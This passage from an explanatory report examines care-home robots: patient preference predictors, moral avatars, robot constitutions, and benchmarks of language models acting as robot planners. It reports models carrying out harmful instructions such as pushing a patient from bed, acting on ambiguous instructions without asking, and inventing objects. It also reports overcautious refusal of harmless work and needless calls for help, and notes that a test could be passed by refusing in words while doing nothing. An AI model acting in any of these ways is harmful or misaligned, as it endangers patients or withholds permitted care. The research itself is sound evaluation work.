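| Prediction | The data are hers, and the tool works for this kind of choice | The tool gives an answer even when it has little to go on |
| Best interests | Her condition and the likely result of each option | The diagnosis is uncertain, and the designers' values fill the gap |

A person has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant facts, see that they apply to her, weigh them and communicate a choice. If Mia is too drunk to do this in the evening, the limit she set while sober should stand. A robot can test capacity by asking someone to explain a choice in her own words, but an emergency may leave no time for that. The man being transferred might shout "Let go of me!" in fright. A robot that took his words literally would drop him, but he wants to be safely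 out of its arms.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write an advance directive, and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. The robot must also match the directive to the right person. If two residents have swapped beds and the robot identifies them by room number, it may withhold resuscitation from the one who wants it.

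Patients' wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. Staff should therefore ask patients about their wishes again after a new diagnosis or a long hospital stay. If a resident tells the robot something that contradicts her directive, the robot should tell a nurse the same day, because during a cardiac arrest it will be too late to resolve the contradiction.

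### How accurately relatives predict

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into two parts. One is the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if she could. The other is the moral claim that the right choice is whatever she would have decided. Relatives often get the factual question wrong.

In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. Nolan, Balch and colleagues attribute such failures to stress, time pressure, misunderstandings and the surrogates' own biases in *Incorporating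 patient values in large language model recommendations*.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and calls surrogates no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But if 70% of patients want a certain treatment, always guessing "yes" will be right 70% of the time, more often than the average surrogate. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we also know how evenly patients' preferences are split.

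Besides improving accuracy, involving a relative can respect the patient's autonomy, because some patients want their daughter to decide even if she might choose differently from them.

### Predictions from survey data

The idea of a *patient preference predictor* dates back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a formal proposal in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. One common form of such a model is:

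P(wants treatment) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a characteristic, and each b is a weight learned from the survey. In an invented example, the sum in the inner brackets is −0.8 for a widow of 85, so the model gives a 31% chance that she would want resuscitation. If she is also religious and this adds 0.6 to the sum, the chance rises to 45%. The model predicts a refusal in both cases, but if she is religious, its prediction is barely better than a guess.

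*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and colleagues, reports the first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning. The team used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that electronic health records are likely to contain, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The team repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy reached 70.6%.

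All three models predicted the participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. This is stronger evidence than the small lead over the 68% from 2006, because that figure came from different people answering different questions. Still, 70.6% is modest, since a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time if 65% of the participants wanted CPR.

### Predictions from the patient's own words

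Critics objected that a survey-based prediction reflects what similar people want, not the patient's own values or reasons. In reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4. This is a language model trained further, or *fine-tuned*, on text by or about one patient, such as her emails, medical records, questionnaires and interviews. Fine-tuning shifts the model's word predictions towards what she would write. If the fine-tuning is too weak, the model may revert to the views most common in its original training data.

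Several recent tests are relevant, but few of them involve a patient's actual treatment choices:

- **Social attitudes:** Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave language models two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had them answer a social survey as those people would. Earp and colleagues report that the models' agreement with the participants was about 85% of the participants' agreement with themselves two weeks later.
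- **Medical scenarios:** NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype that learns from a person's choices in structured scenarios. It agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, but the university gives no sample size, and 13 matches out of 15 would produce the same percentage.
- **Kidney allocation:** *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided.
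- **Simulated incapacity:** Nolan and colleagues gave language models the values of patients in 50 simulated cases. Earp and colleagues say the resulting treatment recommendations were medically reasonable. This tests whether a model can apply known values, which is easier than discovering them. (How far such models change their advice when a patient states her values is the subject of *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026).)

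The 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers after two weeks. If they repeated 80% of them, the models would have matched only 68% of their answers, the same as the surrogates in 2006. Earp and colleagues are right to suggest that about 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the interview study doesn't show that a model can reach it.

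Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the interview study put each transcript directly into the model's prompt, whereas a P4 would learn from years of messages through fine-tuning. She argues that if the patient's records contain a relevant statement, the patient's family and doctors should read it themselves, because fine-tuning discards its date, its context and whether the patient was joking. She also argues that if the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still write a plausible answer in the patient's style, based on what people in general tend to say.

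Marchegiani would instead build a *patient preference retriever* to find what the patient wrote about this kind of decision. It would use vector search, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The family and doctors would see the patient's exact words, with their date and source, grouped by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

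This would make errors much easier to catch. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could justify its prediction by citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. Language models sometimes produce false evidence, so the family would need to see the email itself anyway. But the retriever leaves the family with more work. If a patient never mentioned ventilators but left hundreds of remarks about pain, independence and her faith, someone still has to combine them into an answer. Her exact words may also reveal things she never meant her daughter to read.

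### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

Even if a robot could predict with 95% accuracy whether the woman in the medicine case will refuse her tablets, it would still have to offer them and let her answer, because the decision is hers to make. Supporters of preference predictors can accept this, since they would use a predictor only when the patient can't choose. The prediction then doesn't override any current decision, and they see treatment that fits her earlier values as a way to respect the person she was.

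Some critics think this misses why autonomy matters. On their view, people live autonomously by working out which of their desires to stand by, and a calculation can't do this for them even if it reaches the same result. The disagreement is about whether respecting autonomy requires the patient to take part in the decision or only a result that fits her values. If she has to take part, a daughter's correct guess also fails to respect her autonomy, so this is an objection to substituted judgement in general. Earp and colleagues add that a family can respect a grandfather's refusal of treatment without knowing his reasons.

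It is also unclear what the tool should predict. A patient might want a treatment but refuse it because she is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues think a P4 should identify the treatment that fits her deeper values, even if she would have refused it. This is reasonable when fear keeps a patient from what she wants. But the tests measure how well a tool matches people's stated answers, so they can't show whether it has found their deeper values. A robot that could dismiss a known refusal as mere fear would also be a dangerous proxy.

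One proposal avoids much of this dispute by having a P4 draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve while she is still capable. This would save her some work and leave the decision to her.

### Who may overrule a prediction

Earp and colleagues want relatives and clinicians to remain responsible for the decision. They would let families decline to use a P4, unless the patient was known to want one. But Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* argues that if a P4 worked as well as its supporters hope, surrogates and clinicians might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it, including when they believed another choice was better for the patient.

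A relative could fairly overrule the prediction with evidence the tool lacked, such as a conversation with the patient the week before. A son who says he can't bear to lose his mother deserves sympathy, but he hasn't said anything about what she wants.

A robot should not withhold CPR because of a prediction alone. Nobody can reverse a mistaken decision to withhold it, and staff can ask most residents what they want before they collapse. Suppose that half of the residents who collapse want CPR, and that the tool is right 70.6% of the time and errs equally in both directions. In every 100 cases, a robot that followed the tool would deny CPR to about 15 people who wanted it and spare 35 people an unwanted attempt, compared with a robot that always started CPR. Some people might accept that trade-off for frail residents, whom CPR rarely saves.

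According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, the barrier to clinical use is that the design of these tools ignores the setting, the timing and the people around the patient. Its example is intensive care for severe brain injuries, where doctors often have little time. A tool that needs an afternoon to collect a patient's emails would be useless there. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) see a further role for predictions in slower decisions under the best-interests standard, as information about what the patient cares about.

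### When past and present wishes conflict

A person's wishes from before she had dementia can conflict with her present ones. Suppose a retired teacher wrote at 70 that she would want no treatment to prolong her life if she ever had severe dementia. At 82, she no longer recognises her son, but she enjoys music, her meals and the garden. She then develops pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

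The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1990s that if a patient refused treatment in a directive written before she developed dementia, the directive should prevail over her present wishes. He reasoned that it expresses her view of what made her whole life worthwhile, which she can no longer form or revise. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that a directive should not deprive a contented patient of treatment that serves her present interests. Agnieszka Jaworska, another philosopher, argued that many people with dementia can still value things, not just want them, and that this gives their present wishes their own authority.

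A preference predictor can't settle this dispute, because whoever chooses its training data has already taken a side. A P4 trained on the emails the teacher wrote before her illness will probably predict a refusal, while one trained on how she behaves now may predict that she wants to live. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences she held when she was last autonomous, though they accept that her present attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

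A robot that brings the antibiotics can leave this decision to her doctor and her son, because a first dose can usually wait until they have talked. If she pushes the cup away, the robot should stop and tell a nurse, whatever the directive says, because forcing medicine on a frightened person does harm that she didn't ask for when she wrote the directive and isn't asking for now.

### The moral avatar

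Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, proposes a robot for people who can still make decisions but are too frail to live at home without help. It would act as a *moral avatar*, an extension of its user's moral character. She objects to the Andersons' reliance on ethicists because reasonable people weigh values differently, and the person receiving care has a special claim to decide how to weigh them. Users would choose the avatar's setting themselves, whereas the proposal for a robot with an adjustable character left open who should choose.

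The design combines a fixed list of values with learning:

1. Researchers interview people who need care to find out what values such as health, privacy and independence mean to them.
2. The robot presents its user with everyday situations in which these values conflict, and she chooses what it should do.
3. It infers how she ranks the values and applies her ranking to new situations.
4. She judges its decisions afterwards, and the robot updates her profile. She can override it at any time.

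In one scenario, a user might choose how long the robot should wait before checking on her if she stops moving. A user who fears a stroke may choose five minutes, while one who hates interruptions may choose an hour. Another scenario could come from *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, in which Johnston (2022) asks whether a robot should stop an old person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. Stopping them might prevent a fall but would limit their choice and diminish their dignity.

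Misselhorn considers the objection that people give up part of their moral autonomy by delegating moral decisions to a machine. She replies that the avatar decides only where its user can't, and that answering the scenarios exercises the user's moral judgement. A remote-controlled robot would leave more decisions to the user, but it couldn't remind her to take a tablet she was about to forget. Others argue that care should start from dependence and vulnerability, and that people who wish for independence misunderstand what matters. Misselhorn finds this patronising towards people who want independence, but adds that nobody should have to use such a robot.

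The avatar is still a proposal, and its value depends on honest answers during setup. Johnston doubts that older people can give real informed consent to robotic care, because the information is complex and relatives may press them to accept a robot that relieves the family. A woman whose daughter is sitting beside her may choose more monitoring than she wants. She should be able to respond to the scenarios in private and change her answers later.

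The right to override the robot at any time also assumes that the user keeps her capacity to make decisions. Misselhorn limits the avatar to people without cognitive impairment, but a user may develop dementia after years with the robot, or be confused for an hour after a seizure. Someone has to decide in advance whether her profile or her latest command should then prevail. Misselhorn would also have the robot switch itself off if it became unsafe. That is a reasonable default for a robot that gives reminders, but a robot that is lifting its user would have to put her down first.

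## Language models as the decision-maker

Unlike the moral avatar, which would learn its values from its user, a general-purpose language model already has tendencies from its training. Robotics teams increasingly use such models to decide what a robot does next, so it matters whether they act too readily or hold back too long, and which of the patient's interests they put first.

### From an instruction to a movement

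A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. When it serves as a robot's planner, it usually works in a loop:

1. The robot's software gives the model a picture or description of the scene, an instruction, and a list of things the robot can do.
2. The model writes a plan, or only the next step.
3. A separate controller turns that step into motor commands and moves the body.
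4. The software reports the result, and the model writes the next step.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) used such a loop in a simulated hospital room. The model received the positions of three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical devices, and a list of 11 skills, such as picking up an object. It returned either one skill with its details or a refusal.

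This division of labour limits what the model can decide in the mid-transfer case. A large model often takes longer to write a sentence than the man would take to fall, so the controller has to keep hold of him without waiting for the model. The model can choose between lowering him and continuing the transfer only if the controller can hold him briefly while the model decides, or if the model picks a fallback for each stage before the lift begins. The model does have enough time to decide what to do when the woman refuses her tablets.

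### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language. Developers can put it in the model's prompt, or have a model check each proposed action against it. Nurses and residents can read such rules and suggest changes, which they could hardly do with the numerical conditions in the Andersons' software. But the model may misinterpret the rules or fail to follow them.

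*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) draws its rules from 824 works, mostly science fiction. A language model recalled moments when a robot or AI made an important decision, then wrote a question about each one with several possible answers. The team also generated constitutions from these stories and improved them by amending them automatically. On a smaller set of answers that people had labelled, a model's judgements matched the human ones 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. When the team prompted the model to misbehave, a constitution raised agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%.

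Many of these questions are easy for a person. In the one from *The Terminator*, a defence computer is about to launch nuclear weapons at cities, and every acceptable answer begins with not launching them, so the computer has a safe default. High agreement on such questions is good evidence that written rules help a model reject a terrible action, but we can learn little from it about how the model would choose between several bad ones.

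One of the constitutions, which has eight rules, tells the robot to ask people for guidance when its instructions conflict or it is ethically uncertain, and not to act on its own logic without an outside view. Partway through a transfer, these rules would have the robot call a nurse, but none of the eight covers what it should do with the man until she answers. A care home could add a rule, such as putting a person down on the nearest soft surface if the robot can't finish a lift safely. The home would then choose the fallback in advance, and the model would only have to recognise when it applies.

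The ASIMOV Benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), is closer to care work because it draws on real images and hospital injury reports. Models judged whether situations were desirable, and their judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time when they used the best generated constitution. That was better than when they used human-written rules or no rules, but they still disagreed with people on roughly one judgement in six.

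Injury reports are a good way to learn about common hazards, many of which a robot can avoid by not doing the dangerous act. But a report that a patient broke her hip when a carer lowered her to the floor does not record what would have happened if the carer had kept holding her. A model that learns only from such reports may learn that lowering people is dangerous without learning when it is the least dangerous option.

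### Tests in which holding back is always right

Abstention is a model's choice not to carry out an instruction, or to ask first. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention with 6,069 instructions for 1,250 images from five collections of robot data. Every instruction has a fault that should make the robot abstain. Some refer to an object that isn't there, or to "the wooden block" when there are several. Others ask for the user's favourite drink without naming it, or tell the robot to put a keyboard inside a cup.

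The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. On average, the models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object was missing, but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4's most common mistake was to pick one of the possible targets without asking, and it sometimes invented an object that was not in the picture.

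The 39.0% does not measure how often a robot would hurt people, because the benchmark counts harmless and dangerous guesses equally. A robot that picks the wrong wooden block does no harm, but it could kill someone if it guesses which of two patients a nurse means by "give him his tablets".

GPT-5.4 Mini abstained less often at higher reasoning levels, perhaps because it used the extra effort to find workarounds. When Yeke and colleagues improved the prompt by telling the models that abstaining was allowed and giving them examples, the abstention rate on 1,000 of the tasks rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for the Gemini robotics model and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

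These gains are hard to interpret because the benchmark contains no instruction that a robot should simply carry out, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Near-total refusal can happen in practice. Nakao and Takemoto found that adding a reminder to behave responsibly made one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

Nakao and Takemoto tested refusal more directly by giving 270 harmful instructions to 72 models, such as pushing a patient out of bed or giving one patient another's medicine. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of their responses, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Claude models averaged 13.5% and Llama models 80.7%. Further training on medical text made no consistent difference. The models mostly complied with harmless versions of the same instructions, although Claude Opus 4.6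 refused about a third of them.

The models were worse at refusing instructions to delay an emergency response than at refusing openly destructive ones. In one of the delay instructions, the user tells the robot to ignore a sounding alarm, so the harm comes from doing nothing. But the best score goes to a clear refusal with an ethical explanation, so a robot that said it would not ignore the alarm but then did nothing could probably pass.

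In another instruction, the user tells the robot to increase the oxygen on a life-support machine immediately. The researchers class this as unauthorised use of a medical device. Refusing is usually right, but it might be fatal if the patient were suffocating and no nurse could come.

Both tests treat withholding an action as safe. In Yeke and colleagues' test, the robot works from a single still image, so nothing gets worse while it waits for an answer. The results therefore apply to the start of a lift, when the robot can still ask which patient to move or decline to begin, but hardly at all once the lift is under way.

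### Continuing, recovering or calling a person

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models more choices. Of its 1,632 tasks, 1,092 show a single image and 540 show a sequence of two to eight frames from an unfolding event. A language model wrote the scenarios, a video generator produced the images, and experts checked the answers. To pass a task, a model must choose the right type of response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step.

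The table gives the six types of response and how often two leading models chose the wrong one in the sequences.

| Correct response | When it applies | Claude Opus 5.5 wrong | GPT-6 Astra wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| Clarify | The robot needs more information first | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| Constrain | The task is acceptable with precautions | 30.9% | 29.6% |
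| Recover | Something failed, but the robot can put it right | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| Escalate | A person has to intervene | 9.4% | 9.4% |

On the full test, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences, the best result of any existing model. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.8% and 57.2%. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly identified both the response and the risk in a sequence that needed precautions, its proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time.

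Claude Opus 5.5 usually recognised when the robot needed a person's help, but it also called for help in 22.2% of the sequences in which the robot could have recovered by itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover without help in 84.9% of the cases that required a person. Training a smaller Qwen model on 40,000 safety examples raised its score on the sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%, but also raised its rate of unnecessary calls for help from 7.1% to 55.6%. On a night shift with one nurse, each unnecessary call may take her away from a resident who needs her.

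These results seem to contradict the finding that models act too readily. Claude Opus 5.5 held back or added restrictions in 49.2% of the single-image tasks that it could simply have carried out. The models are newer and the hazards more obvious, but the response options given to the models probably matter too. Cui and colleagues list refusing, asking and calling for help as possible responses. In the earlier test, a prompt offering such options was enough to raise abstention more than fivefold. A model's caution in one test therefore doesn't reliably predict its caution under a different prompt.

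Cui and colleagues come closer to cases without a safe default because a robot can fail their test by doing nothing. However, they still expect the robot to turn to a person whenever damage continues, the situation is irreversible or the robot has no reliable remedy, which would include the case of the failing arm. The model must also propose an immediate next step, so "hold him and call the nurse" might pass where "call the nurse" alone would not.

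However, the sequence ends there, without showing what happens if the nurse takes five minutes. None of the six responses covers a robot that has no good remedy and no one who can come in time, which is the ICD's normal situation. Such cases would need a seventh response, choosing the least harmful option now, and experts might disagree about which option that is. They mostly agree on the existing sequences. When three further experts labelled a sample without seeing the official answers, their majority choice matched those answers 91.7% of the time.

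### Bias towards inaction

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or lesser harm caused by action. It differs from abstention because a model may fully understand the situation and still let the worse harm happen.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder presented realistic moral dilemmas to a representative sample of Americans and to models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, which did not happen with people. Comparing models with and without chatbot training suggested that this training was the likely source of both biases.

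Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, object that the paired comparison used only 13 pairs of cases. They built 218. In one pair, a deer hit by a driver lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for permission, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him.

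A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. Its answers consistently favor inaction, not a particular outcome for the deer. Lee and colleagues count this pattern as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. Seven of their eight main results are below.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
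|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In each of the three families where the team tested two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least of any model, but it often intervened in both versions, which is just as inconsistent.

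These rates are higher than a random set of dilemmas would give, because the team used a language model to generate arguments from five moral theories and kept only the cases on which the theories conflicted. The average omission bias was about 30% on these cases, compared with 17% on a random sample from the same pool. A more serious flaw is that "no" always means inaction in this test, so a model that merely tends to answer "no", as Cheung and colleagues found most did, would appear to have omission bias.

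Lee and colleagues reduced the bias by having models state a relevant moral principle before they answered. Asking for a provisional answer and then an argument against it made the bias worse on average. They suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction may then rationalise it. A robot's software could therefore prompt the model to judge which outcome is better for the patient before it decides whether to intervene. But stating a principle first also made models more likely to choose action both times, so designers should check for bias towards action as well as inaction.

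In the middle of a lift, it isn't obvious which of a robot's options counts as inaction. If the software describes the transfer as under way and gives the model the choice of interrupting it, a biased model may continue the transfer. If the robot is described as paused and the choice is whether to resume, the same model may leave the robot holding the man while the arm weakens. Engineers can test for this by describing the same fault both ways and checking whether the model makes the same choice.

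Omissions are also common in models' medical advice. In the NOHARM study, which David Wu and colleagues released in December 2025, 31 models gave advice on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists. Experts rated how much each of 4,249 possible tests, treatments and other steps would help or harm the patient. Models could err by recommending something harmful (commission) or by leaving out something the patient needed (omission). They gave potentially severely harmful advice in up to 22% of cases, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions. The best models were still safer than generalist physicians.

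An omission in this sense doesn't prove that the model favors inaction, because it may have left out the step by mistake or to keep its answer short. The risk to the patient is the same in either case. If a model plans a transfer but omits checking the wheelchair's brakes, the patient may fall even if every action it recommends is harmless. A safety filter that only looks for dangerous actions would approve the plan.

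### Which values models favour

A model can be free of omission bias and still put safety or fairness ahead of what the patient wants. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American physicians. Each dilemma has two defensible recommendations and no obvious third option, and the decision is hard to postpone. In this respect, the dilemmas are closer to the situation of a robot without a safe default than the tests with images are.

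For each dilemma, the team recorded whether each recommendation promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting the second recommendation's scores from the first's gives a difference, Δ, for autonomy (A), beneficence (B), nonmaleficence (N) and justice (J). The team then looked for the weights that best explain a decision-maker's choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

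Here p is the probability of choosing the first recommendation. In one case, the first recommendation is to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will, and the second is to discharge him. Keeping him promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice, while discharging him does the reverse. The differences are therefore −2 for autonomy, +2 for beneficence, +2 for nonmaleficence and −2 for justice. With invented weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in the same order, the sum is −0.4, and the decision-maker would keep him in hospital about 40% of the time. If the weight of autonomy falls to 0.2, the sum becomes +0.4 and the probability rises to about 60%.

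The team converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy made up 43.7% of the physicians' combined profile. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of individual physicians, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. A robot using one of these four might be quick to override the woman who refuses her tablets.

The shares depend on how the researchers labelled the recommendations. When other physicians relabelled them, the top value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed less, so the evidence that some models differ from most doctors is stronger than the evidence for what any particular model values most.

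The models were also much more consistent than the physicians as a group. Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to each model ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians supported the same recommendation. Consistency is useful within one emergency, as the dithering e-puck showed. But if every robot in a chain of care homes uses the same model, all the residents get the same answer even where their doctors would have disagreed.

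The patient's own wishes should reduce this uniformity. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* tested this by adding a statement of the patient's values to two medical cases, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models were therefore given information that a preference predictor has to infer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. The sensitivity index is the change in this rating divided by 4, the largest possible change.

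The models' self-reports listed the patient's values as acknowledged every time, but their average index was only between 0.13 and 0.27, a change of about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Statements about quality and length of life had more effect than most, with an average index of 0.28, and statements about autonomy had the least, at 0.09. DeepSeek-R1 always moved in the direction the patient wanted, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 62.5% of the time.

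When the patient expressed no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point difference is larger than the average change in any model's score in response to what the patient said. In this study, the choice of model affected the advice more than the patient's values did. A small change may be right when the medical facts leave little room for choice. The study was also small and each model rated its own advice, so the result needs a larger test with independent ratings.

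Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, found a different priority when they asked 11 models to choose between two actions in 208 cases of rare disease. All the models chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. The models mostly favoured distributing resources equally over giving more to those in greatest need. If one resident had fallen and another wanted a drink, a robot that followed this pattern might divide its time equally between them.

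GPT models had 5.7 times the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy when an individual made the decision than when a committee did. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. But they compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within one case, so the difference may arise because committees face other kinds of autonomy problem. They also tested no physicians, so it is unclear whether doctors would have chosen justice less often than the models.

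When autonomy and beneficence conflicted in the rare-disease cases, the models consistently chose autonomy. In Chandak and colleagues' study, four of the models gave autonomy little weight. The two studies used different cases and mostly different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But given both results, a designer can't safely assume that language models in general respect a patient's wishes, or that they don't. The designer would have to test the chosen model on the decisions the robot will face.

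### Triage without an agreed right answer

Most of the tests with images compare a model's answer with an official one. DARPA, the American military's research agency, took another approach in its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022. The programme concerns triage, or deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. Experienced medics often disagree about this, so there is no agreed answer to train a machine on. DARPA instead wants to find out whether an algorithm can reflect the priorities of a trusted person, and whether people would then be willing to leave such decisions to it.

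In 2024, Brian Hu and colleagues in the programme published an early experiment, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible choices by six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, the idea that some people deserve help more than others. They then prompted models from the Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2 families to decide like someone with more or less of an attribute. The prompts could steer the models' choices, which is encouraging for care homes that want a robot to follow their own priorities. The models are now several generations old, and the experiment did not test whether medics would trust them with real casualties.

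This approach suits a robot without a safe default because it doesn't require experts to agree. Its weakness is that the robot can copy a person's mistakes. A nurse might be willing to leave decisions to a robot that shares her habit of underestimating pain in people with dementia. Willingness to delegate is therefore worth measuring only alongside patient outcomes.

### From written answers to physical conduct

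None of these experiments put a model in control of a robot that was touching a person. The written dilemmas state the relevant facts, but a robot holding the man would have to estimate from its sensor readings whether he is in pain, how much strength the arm has left and how far away the chair is. If those estimates were wrong, a choice that was sound based on them could still be disastrous.

The chosen action also has to work, but in Nakao and Takemoto's simulation a mock server acknowledged every command, so the model received no feedback about failures such as a patient slipping or a gripper jamming. A dilemma with only two answers also leaves out other actions a robot could take, such as moving closer to the unsteady resident while speaking to them. A model might therefore behave better when controlling a robot than when answering a written dilemma, if it uses these options to act in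 stages.

A more relevant test would use a situation where stopping, waiting and calling for help all cause some harm, and specify how quickly each harm grows. The model would have to choose repeatedly as the situation changed. Experts could mark several choices as acceptable instead of one, and engineers could run the model's choices on a real robot with a weighted manikin. Such a test would at least show whether the model produced a plan before the arm failed.

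The versions tested matter as well. The table lists the main ones in the studies with enough detail to compare.

| Study | Main versions tested |
|---|---|
| Yeke and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.5 27B |
| Cui and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 models, up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3.1 series |
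| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 |
| *The Value Sensitivity Gap* | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |

Only Cui and colleagues tested the leading models of autumn 2026. The general-purpose models in the other rows have newer successors, and those in Cheung and colleagues' study are older still. Nakao and Takemoto found that more recent models generally carried out fewer harmful instructions, but within the Claude family, the versions that carried out the fewest also refused more harmless ones. A routine software update may give a care robot a new model, which could change its response to a refused tablet or a failing arm. The home would need to repeat its tests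 before using the robot again.

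## Leaving the decision to people, and who answers for it

A care home robot can pass some hard choices to a person instead of leaving them all to a rule or a language model. Engineers call this a *handover*. It helps only if the person can take over in time, which depends on how long each step takes and what the robot does meanwhile.

### The steps of a handover

A complete handover has five steps:

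1. The robot detects that a decision is beyond it, or that its rules require a person.
2. It starts a holding action that limits the harm for now, such as keeping the man still.
3. It alerts someone who is able and allowed to decide.
4. It gives that person the few facts they need.
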